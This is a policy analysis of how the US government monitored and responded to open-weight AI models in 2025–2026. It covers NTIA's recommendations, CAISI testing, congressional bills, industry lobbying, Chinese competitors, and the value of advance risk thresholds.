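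Publishing a model's weights gives outsiders the model, so it would almost certainly count as deployment. The bill would therefore require testing before publication, NTIA's second element, for large American open-weight models, which the August framework reportedly exempts. It would have two weaknesses as a monitoring program. Its cutoff is based on computation, a measure NTIA had warned would go out of date, and the department would struggle to enforce the requirement against a company in Beijing. There is no sign that Congress has passed the bill.

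In the week of Trump's June 2026 order, members of both parties released a discussion draft of a bill for comment, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The bill, which had not been formally introduced, would create a national framework for governing AI and temporarily override certain state laws. Its effect on open-weight models would depend partly on which laws it overrode. California and New York now require developers of the most advanced models to disclose safety information and report incidents. If Congress suspended those requirements without replacing them, officials would know less about large American models, including any with open weights.

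The annual defense authorization law for fiscal 2026, which Trump signed in December 2025, ordered the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's AI from its systems. It also created a team to develop a common way of assessing the AI models the department uses. Both provisions cover the Pentagon's own use of AI, and neither creates a program to monitor the models that attackers or the public can download.

Another bill, which had advanced by September 2026, would promote the adoption of American open-source models and publicize the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI* (2026). The publicity could inform buyers, but it would cover only one country's models, as the House investigation did.

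### Lobbying over open weights

The July letter against "premature restrictions" on open weights had more than 270 signatories by August 3, according to EconoTimes' *Technology Coalition Urges U.S. to Avoid Premature Open-Weight AI Limits* (2026). The signatories conceded that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because developers lose control of them and modified copies are hard to trace. But they argued that defenders need models as capable as attackers' and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure, as summarized in Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026). They also wrote, in the letter hosted by Microsoft (2026), that open weights let customers avoid being locked into one provider.

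OpenAI signed the letter on July 24. Two days earlier, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) had reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. A company can believe both that such models are risky and that restricting them would be premature. Both companies sell access to closed models and stand to gain from closer scrutiny of open ones, so legislators had reason to want evidence from someone else.

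The Business Software Alliance (BSA), which represents makers of business software, welcomed NTIA's 2024 report in *NTIA Report Recognizes Role of Open Source AI*. In July 2026, BSA (2026) asked the Senate Commerce Committee for a single national standard with narrow safeguards for frontier models that threaten national security. In *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*, Dille (2026) reported that BSA urged lawmakers on December 2 to preserve access to these models, arguing that companies in every sector benefit from them, partly through lower costs.

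BSA had set out its reasoning in August in *Supporting Choice in the AI Model Ecosystem* (2026), where its chief executive, Victoria Espinel, argued that restrictions would raise costs and reduce competition. She wanted the law to tie responsibility to how an organization uses a model, regardless of how the developer released it, and asked agencies not to rule out products built on open models. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) similarly argues that domestic rules penalizing open models would leave leadership in them to other countries.

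The chairmen accepted much of the economic case, agreeing that businesses choose Chinese models for sensible reasons and that the highest-ranked American open-weight model was only tenth in the ranking they consulted, behind six Chinese ones. To address the cost of restrictions, they proposed a national effort to build American models that companies could download instead. They wrote that the country should not take five years to discover how much of it "runs on AI shaped by the CCP", the Chinese Communist Party.

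The two sides are closer than their rhetoric suggests. A ban on Chinese models in federal contracts does not ban open models as a category, so it technically fits BSA's request for neutral procurement. But in practice it would exclude many of the best open models until American ones improve, which is probably why software companies worry about it.

The argument is also mostly about restrictions. Espinel asked the government for guidance on checking where open models come from and for investment in shared evaluation frameworks and red-teaming tools. A senator who wanted to fund NTIA's program could cite BSA in support of much of it.

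The *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), sent by Senator Schiff's office in August, argued that the administration's "ad hoc and unpredictable approach" to American models gave companies more reason to adopt Chinese open-weight ones. If a company fears that the government might switch off a closed model overnight, as happened with Fable 5 in June, a model it has already downloaded looks safer. Thresholds announced in advance would reduce that fear.

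### What a new majority can change

Democrats won both houses in the November elections and take control in January 2027. Any bill that has not become law by then expires, and its sponsors must reintroduce it. Garbarino and Moolenaar will lose their chairmanships. The new majority will also have to decide whether to continue the China committee, which the House created by resolution, so the 12 recommendations may need new sponsors.

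The new chairs can hold hearings and issue subpoenas without the president's consent. They could demand the unpublished August framework, ask the NSA whether it tests open-weight models, and find out why CAISI stopped publishing. Officials would find a subpoena harder to ignore than Khanna's August letter to Lutnick, though they could still withhold classified material from the public or fight the demand in court.

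Congress also has some influence through spending. A new majority could increase CAISI's budget on the condition that it test open-weight models from every country. But the president can veto spending bills like any others, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses. A law that required tests before publication or set thresholds for restricting weights would therefore need Trump's agreement or many Republican votes.

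Congress cannot recall Kimi K3.1 Pro or Zhipu's latest model from the people who have downloaded them. It could fund better defenses against both and have a monitoring program running before the next generation of open models arrives. But if open models keep trailing closed ones by the current lag, that generation will match today's best closed models within months.

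## What the American record says about wait-and-see policy

NTIA wanted the government to study open-weight models continuously, guided by a list of risks. But officials usually examined models when a Chinese model succeeded or a new model turned out to be very good at hacking. Their response depended largely on how much power they had over the developer.

### How the cases compare

The table compares five cases from 2025 and 2026.

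| Case | What prompted officials to look | Whom they examined | Threshold set beforehand | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI's tests of DeepSeek, 2025 | The sudden success of R1 | A Chinese open-weight developer | None | Warnings to buyers, and a law removing DeepSeek from Pentagon systems |
| House investigation, April to November 2026 | American companies' use of Chinese models | Airbnb, Anysphere and DoorDash | None | Twelve recommendations |
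| June 2026 order and August framework | The hacking ability of Mythos Preview | American closed-weight developers | None, though the order called for a classified one | Voluntary reviews of up to 30 days |
| Export directive of June 12, 2026 | A way around Fable 5's safeguards | Anthropic, a closed-weight developer | None published | A worldwide shutdown of Fable 5 for almost three weeks |
| Assessment of Kimi K3, July 2026 | A strong new Chinese model | Moonshot AI, an open-weight developer | None | Accusations of theft, but no public warning about hacking |

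As far as the public record shows, none of these cases began because a measurement crossed a threshold that officials had set in advance. The framework's exemption for open models may have changed since early August. According to PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026), by August 13 the White House was preparing to add powerful open-weight models to its voluntary tests. There is no public sign that it has done so.

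Cases that made the news will tend to show officials reacting to news, so the pattern needs a stricter test. If CAISI had worked from a list of risks, it would probably have evaluated American open-weight models in their own right and repeated its biological tests on a schedule. It did neither publicly. It used OpenAI's gpt-oss only for comparison, and its evaluations of Chinese models included no sensitive biological requests until July 2026.

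Abusive images are a partial exception. NTIA had found its clearest evidence of harm there, and in 2025 Congress passed the Take It Down Act, for reasons unrelated to China. The act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. But it targets the people who post the images and the platforms that host them, and Congress did not need to monitor any models to write it.

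Rivalry and danger are hard to separate as motives for testing. Most of the strongest open models in 2026 were Chinese, so an agency that cared only about danger would have tested many of the same models. The neglect of gpt-oss, an American model, suggests that nationality mattered too, but that is only one case, and agencies may have tested other models in secret.

Officials' work in 2024 fits the pattern less well. The AI Safety Institute signed its first testing agreements and drafted its appendix on biological weapons before DeepSeek released R1, so officials analyzed a set of dangers without a shock to prompt them. But they did not turn that draft into regular measurements.

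Officials acted fastest and most forcefully against Anthropic, an American company that could switch its models off. They had little power over Moonshot and took no visible action over Kimi K3's hacking ability. Kimi K3 was less capable at hacking than the model behind Fable 5, but no American agency appears to have responded in public to the stronger Kimi K3.1 Pro either.

### Restraint because the evidence was thin

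Whether waiting was a mistake depends partly on what it was supposed to achieve. For many commenters on NTIA's study, the aim was to avoid a harmful ban. *Policy Approaches*, the chapter on the government's options in NTIA's 2024 report, quotes the data company Databricks as seeing the biggest risks in a ban, which it said would hurt productivity, science and competition. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, argued that open weights let many more people study how to make models safe than the few who work at industry laboratories.

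NTIA largely agreed, and several policy groups approved. New America's *NTIA’s Report Rightly Recognizes Open Foundation Models’ Importance* praised the focus on marginal risk. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *NTIA Report Reveals Support for Open AI Models* noted NTIA had set a "relatively high standard" for intervention. In 2026, the American Action Forum's *Rethinking the Open Source AI Debate* still called for an evidence-based approach that did not treat open models as the problem.

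By that standard, the decision not to restrict open models has held up fairly well. A ban would certainly have hurt researchers and businesses, while the public record contains few attacks in which an open model was clearly decisive. The breach of South Korean financial institutions in autumn 2026 may be one, but it is unclear how much the attacker's DeepSeek model helped. Brookings adds that open systems are not inherently less secure than closed ones. According to the July industry letter that Microsoft hosts, people in the 1980s widely expected software to advance only under companies' tight control, but open-source software now supports most of the internet.

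The history of software is encouraging about innovation, but we can learn less from it about misuse. Users can install a fix when someone finds a flaw in an open-source program, but nobody can send out a fix that removes a dangerous ability from the copies of a model that attackers already have.

Evidence can also be scarce because few people have looked for it. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security told NTIA that none of the small studies so far had evaluated how much models trained on relevant data, such as virology literature, would help someone develop a biological weapon. Two years later, CAISI's biological test of GLM-5.2 did not answer that question either, because it did not check whether the model's answers were correct.

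Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made this point in a statement Anthropic published on July 27, 2026. He agreed with much of the industry letter but rejected its claim that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He worried that in biology, a capable model might quickly help someone turn a virus into a weapon, while developing and distributing a defense would take years. He wanted tests to answer such questions. His company has a commercial interest here, but his objection is sound, because the absence of proof is reassuring only to the extent that someone has looked for it.

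### Monitoring as the condition for restraint

NTIA recommended waiting so that the government could learn more while preserving the option of restricting future models. An example with invented numbers shows how much of the value of waiting comes from learning.

Suppose the next generation of open models has a 10% chance of causing 100 units of harm and a 90% chance of causing none. A restriction would prevent the harm but cause a loss of 20 units in research and competition. If the government knows nothing more, it should allow publication, because the expected harm is 10 units (10% of 100), which is less than the 20 units lost under a restriction.

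If a reliable test could reveal in advance which kind of generation is coming, the government would restrict the models only in the bad case, for an expected loss of 2 units (10% of 20). The test would therefore be worth 8 units, which a government that waits without testing gives up. Without the test, allowing publication is still the better choice.

Real tests are less valuable because they make mistakes and can arrive late, but the example still illustrates the main complaint about the American record. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) makes the general argument that governments that demand too much evidence before regulating will neglect some risks. It concludes that regulation should first aim to help people identify and study those risks. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* observes that governments are promoting open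 models while the risks "remain largely unaddressed".

Daniel Remler, a former State Department adviser who wrote *Red Lines* (2026) for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), made a similar criticism of CAISI in Just Security, calling the government's tests of Chinese models "slow and sporadic". He wrote that CAISI lacked a clear directive from the commerce secretary and enough money for regular tests, and that better measurements would help officials set risk thresholds.

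People who share this view disagree about how much power the testers need. Amodei wanted mandatory tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* suggested that models should have to pass risk assessments to enter the American market. Tech Policy Press's *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* argued that reviews would have no force without a ban on dangerous models that failed them. A less strict approach would be to release models in stages. Anthony Barrett proposed to NTIA in 2024 that developers withhold the weights until an initial period of controlled access had revealed no substantial risks. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) also recommends tiered release, along with investment in safeguards and in society's preparedness.

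The main objection to monitoring is its cost, which Remler's estimate suggests would be modest. He thought $60 million a year would pay for a robust testing operation, including regular evaluations of Chinese models. That is about six times CAISI's budget but far less than the roughly $5 billion cost of the program to remove Chinese network equipment.

A better objection is that officials might have chosen bad thresholds. In 2024 they might well have based one on the amount of training computation, as they did for the reporting rule and the export rule, and that threshold would soon have been out of date. A poor threshold can cause a needless restriction or make officials feel safe when they are not. This risk is a good reason to revise thresholds often and to have a person review the result before officials act, as NTIA proposed, but a weaker reason to have no thresholds. Without them, officials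 have to settle the standard during a crisis, as they did with Fable 5.

CAISI measured the lag and published its results for a time, so it would be unfair to call the whole record inaction. But the critics are right that nobody had said publicly what result would change the policy on open weights.

### Foreign models and the limits of restriction

In the example, the test is worth 8 units only if the government can restrict the models afterward. By 2026, Chinese developers were ahead in open models, so an American ban would have removed the weaker American models and left attackers free to download the better Chinese ones.

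Several writers conclude that the government should put its effort elsewhere. R Street Institute's *Model Panic* asks whether limiting access to one provider controls a capability or only decides who can get it easily. Its test case is Anthropic's restrictions on Mythos Preview, a model that rivals soon matched. An August article in Just Security accepts that export controls may gain time but argues that they cannot determine who leads in AI once open weights have spread innovation around the world.

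If restriction cannot work, competition becomes more important. Williams (2026), in *China’s Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, warned that the US strategy of betting on the most advanced models could be losing ground to a cheaper, open alternative. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, wanted the US to make safer open-weight models a national priority so that it would not leave open-weight development to China.

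Gupta, Fuller and Speer make the most specific proposal in *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (Manhattan Institute, 2026). They argue that developers often build on Chinese models because American companies release open weights too irregularly to plan around. The leading American laboratories want protection from antitrust law so that they can cooperate against theft and distillation. Under the proposal, laboratories that claimed this protection would have to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once the models had passed independent risk evaluations.

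This plan needs testers as much as NTIA's did, and so does a policy of defense. Suppose we change the example so that the government cannot restrict a foreign model but can spend 10 units on defenses that would halve the harm, from 100 units to 50. Without a test, the defenses aren't worth buying, because the total expected cost would be 15 units (10 plus 10% of 50), compared with 10 for doing nothing. With a reliable test, the government would buy them only in the bad case, for an expected cost of 6 units (10% of 60). The test is worth 4 units instead of 8, which is still a good deal. Some defenses, such as faster software updates, are worth paying for without any test, but a warning would help officials decide how urgently hospitals need them.

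The assumption that China will keep publishing its best models is also becoming less safe. FDD's *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026) describes a July Reuters report that Beijing was considering export controls on Chinese models, similar to the controls Washington had just placed on Anthropic's. The Commerce Ministry had met with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, and according to CNAS (2026), the options went as far as barring public release. In *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, Cheung and Wang (2026) saw officials moving toward a system that would let companies release basic capabilities freely, require a security review for advanced ones, and keep the most sensitive models inside China.

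Beijing announced draft export controls in October, which CNAS discussed in the article *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* AsiaOne reported that the draft exempted technology already released as open source and would simplify licensing for open-source exports. But if China does start to withhold its strongest models, the best model an attacker can download may again be American, and US decisions about whether to publish models would matter much more.

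That was closer to the situation when NTIA wrote its report. As *The Open Weight Paradox* recounts, Meta released Llama 3.1, including a 405-billion-parameter version, on July 23, 2024, one week before the report. The argument from Chinese competition is therefore more useful for guiding policy in 2026 than for justifying the lack of preparation in 2024. It will remain useful only while the Chinese lead lasts, so someone has to keep measuring that lead as well.

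### Four months from Mythos to a framework

All of this depends on how quickly the government can act. The time it has to spare before open models catch up is:

spare time = lag + advance notice − response time

Officials finished the framework for reviewing models like Mythos Preview in early August 2026, about four months after Anthropic announced that model in April. UK AISI estimated in July that open-weight models trail the leading models in hacking by four to seven months. At that lag, and with no advance notice, a four-month response would finish zero to three months before open-weight models catch up. Recent estimates range more widely, from three to eight months, so the response could come anywhere from one month too late to four months early. Seeing a model 30 days before release would give the government about one more month.

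The actual outcome falls within this range. In September, an American developer judged an open-weight model from Zhipu comparable to Mythos Preview, which was then five months old. By then, the framework had been ready for about a month.

So the government designed a voluntary process shortly before open models reportedly caught up. But the framework reportedly excluded open models, and by early December, eight months after the Mythos announcement, the government still had no public plan for an open model with such abilities. A single case is also not enough to predict how long the next response would take. Officials could move faster by reusing their benchmarks, but a binding rule would probably take longer than a voluntary one.

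Other steps took anywhere from a few days to most of a year.

| Government step | Time taken |
|---|---|
| Export directive, after the release of Fable 5 | 3 days |
| CAISI's test of DeepSeek R1, after its release | Within a week |
| Executive order, after the Mythos announcement | About 2 months |
| August framework, after the Mythos announcement | About 4 months |
| Reporting rule for developers, after BIS proposed it | Unfinished after 4 months, when Trump revoked the order behind it |
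| Publication of CAISI's results on R1, after its release | 8 months |
| NTIA's study, after Biden ordered it | 9 months |

Officials moved fastest when they believed they already had the legal power and there was a single American company to use it on. If a new capability prompted another study that took as long as NTIA's, open models would probably match it before the study was finished.

Remler recalled that CAISI tested R1 within a week, but that the results sat for months because the Commerce Department's leadership was indecisive. NTIA's thresholds were meant to speed up such decisions by getting officials to agree in advance on what a test result would mean.

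### The change of administration and the original design

Some of the delay over R1 may have been bad timing, since DeepSeek released the model on the day Trump took office. The change of administration also explains why some of the work stopped or narrowed, but thresholds, a lead agency and clear legal authority were already missing in 2024.

The Trump administration ended the reporting duty and the export rule on closed weights, and it narrowed CAISI's instructions. *The Open Weight Paradox* treats the administration's December 2025 decision to allow sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China as a sign of a broader shift away from Biden's restrictions. A Democratic successor to Biden would probably have kept at least some of the earlier measures.

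The Biden administration had almost six months to act on NTIA's report, but it set no threshold for open-weight models and put nobody in charge of the monitoring program. Six months is a short time to set up a federal program, and officials may have planned to do more later. But NTIA had set no deadline, so they were under no pressure to hurry.

The end of the reporting duty also suggests that its legal basis mattered, because a statute would have been harder to undo than an executive order. Even a statute might not have been enough, since Congress could have withheld funding.

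NTIA could not have fixed this by itself, but it could have proposed a lead agency and a budget and worked out which laws would support a restriction. The legal gap remained in August 2026, when Cheung and Wang wrote that China, by supporting open weights, was exploiting the lack of American legal tools for regulating published weights.

The administration's reversal is another reason not to attribute everything to its opposition to regulation. In May 2026, it signed new testing agreements with companies. *US to Evaluate Upcoming Models* called this an abrupt change from its earlier focus on removing Biden-era barriers. The June order came after weeks of conflict inside the White House, according to The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order*. CEPA's *AI Confusion* found officials still divided over Kimi K3 later that summer. Some wanted to restrict Chinese models,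 while others were convinced that protectionism would backfire.

An administration that could change its mind this quickly might have used a monitoring program if it had inherited one. An office with a list of indicators could have told officials in April how long they probably had before an open model matched Mythos Preview, and which responses were legally possible. Thresholds would have given both sides of the argument over Chinese models the same measurements and a deadline for deciding, though they would not have ended the argument, which was partly about trade and industrial policy.
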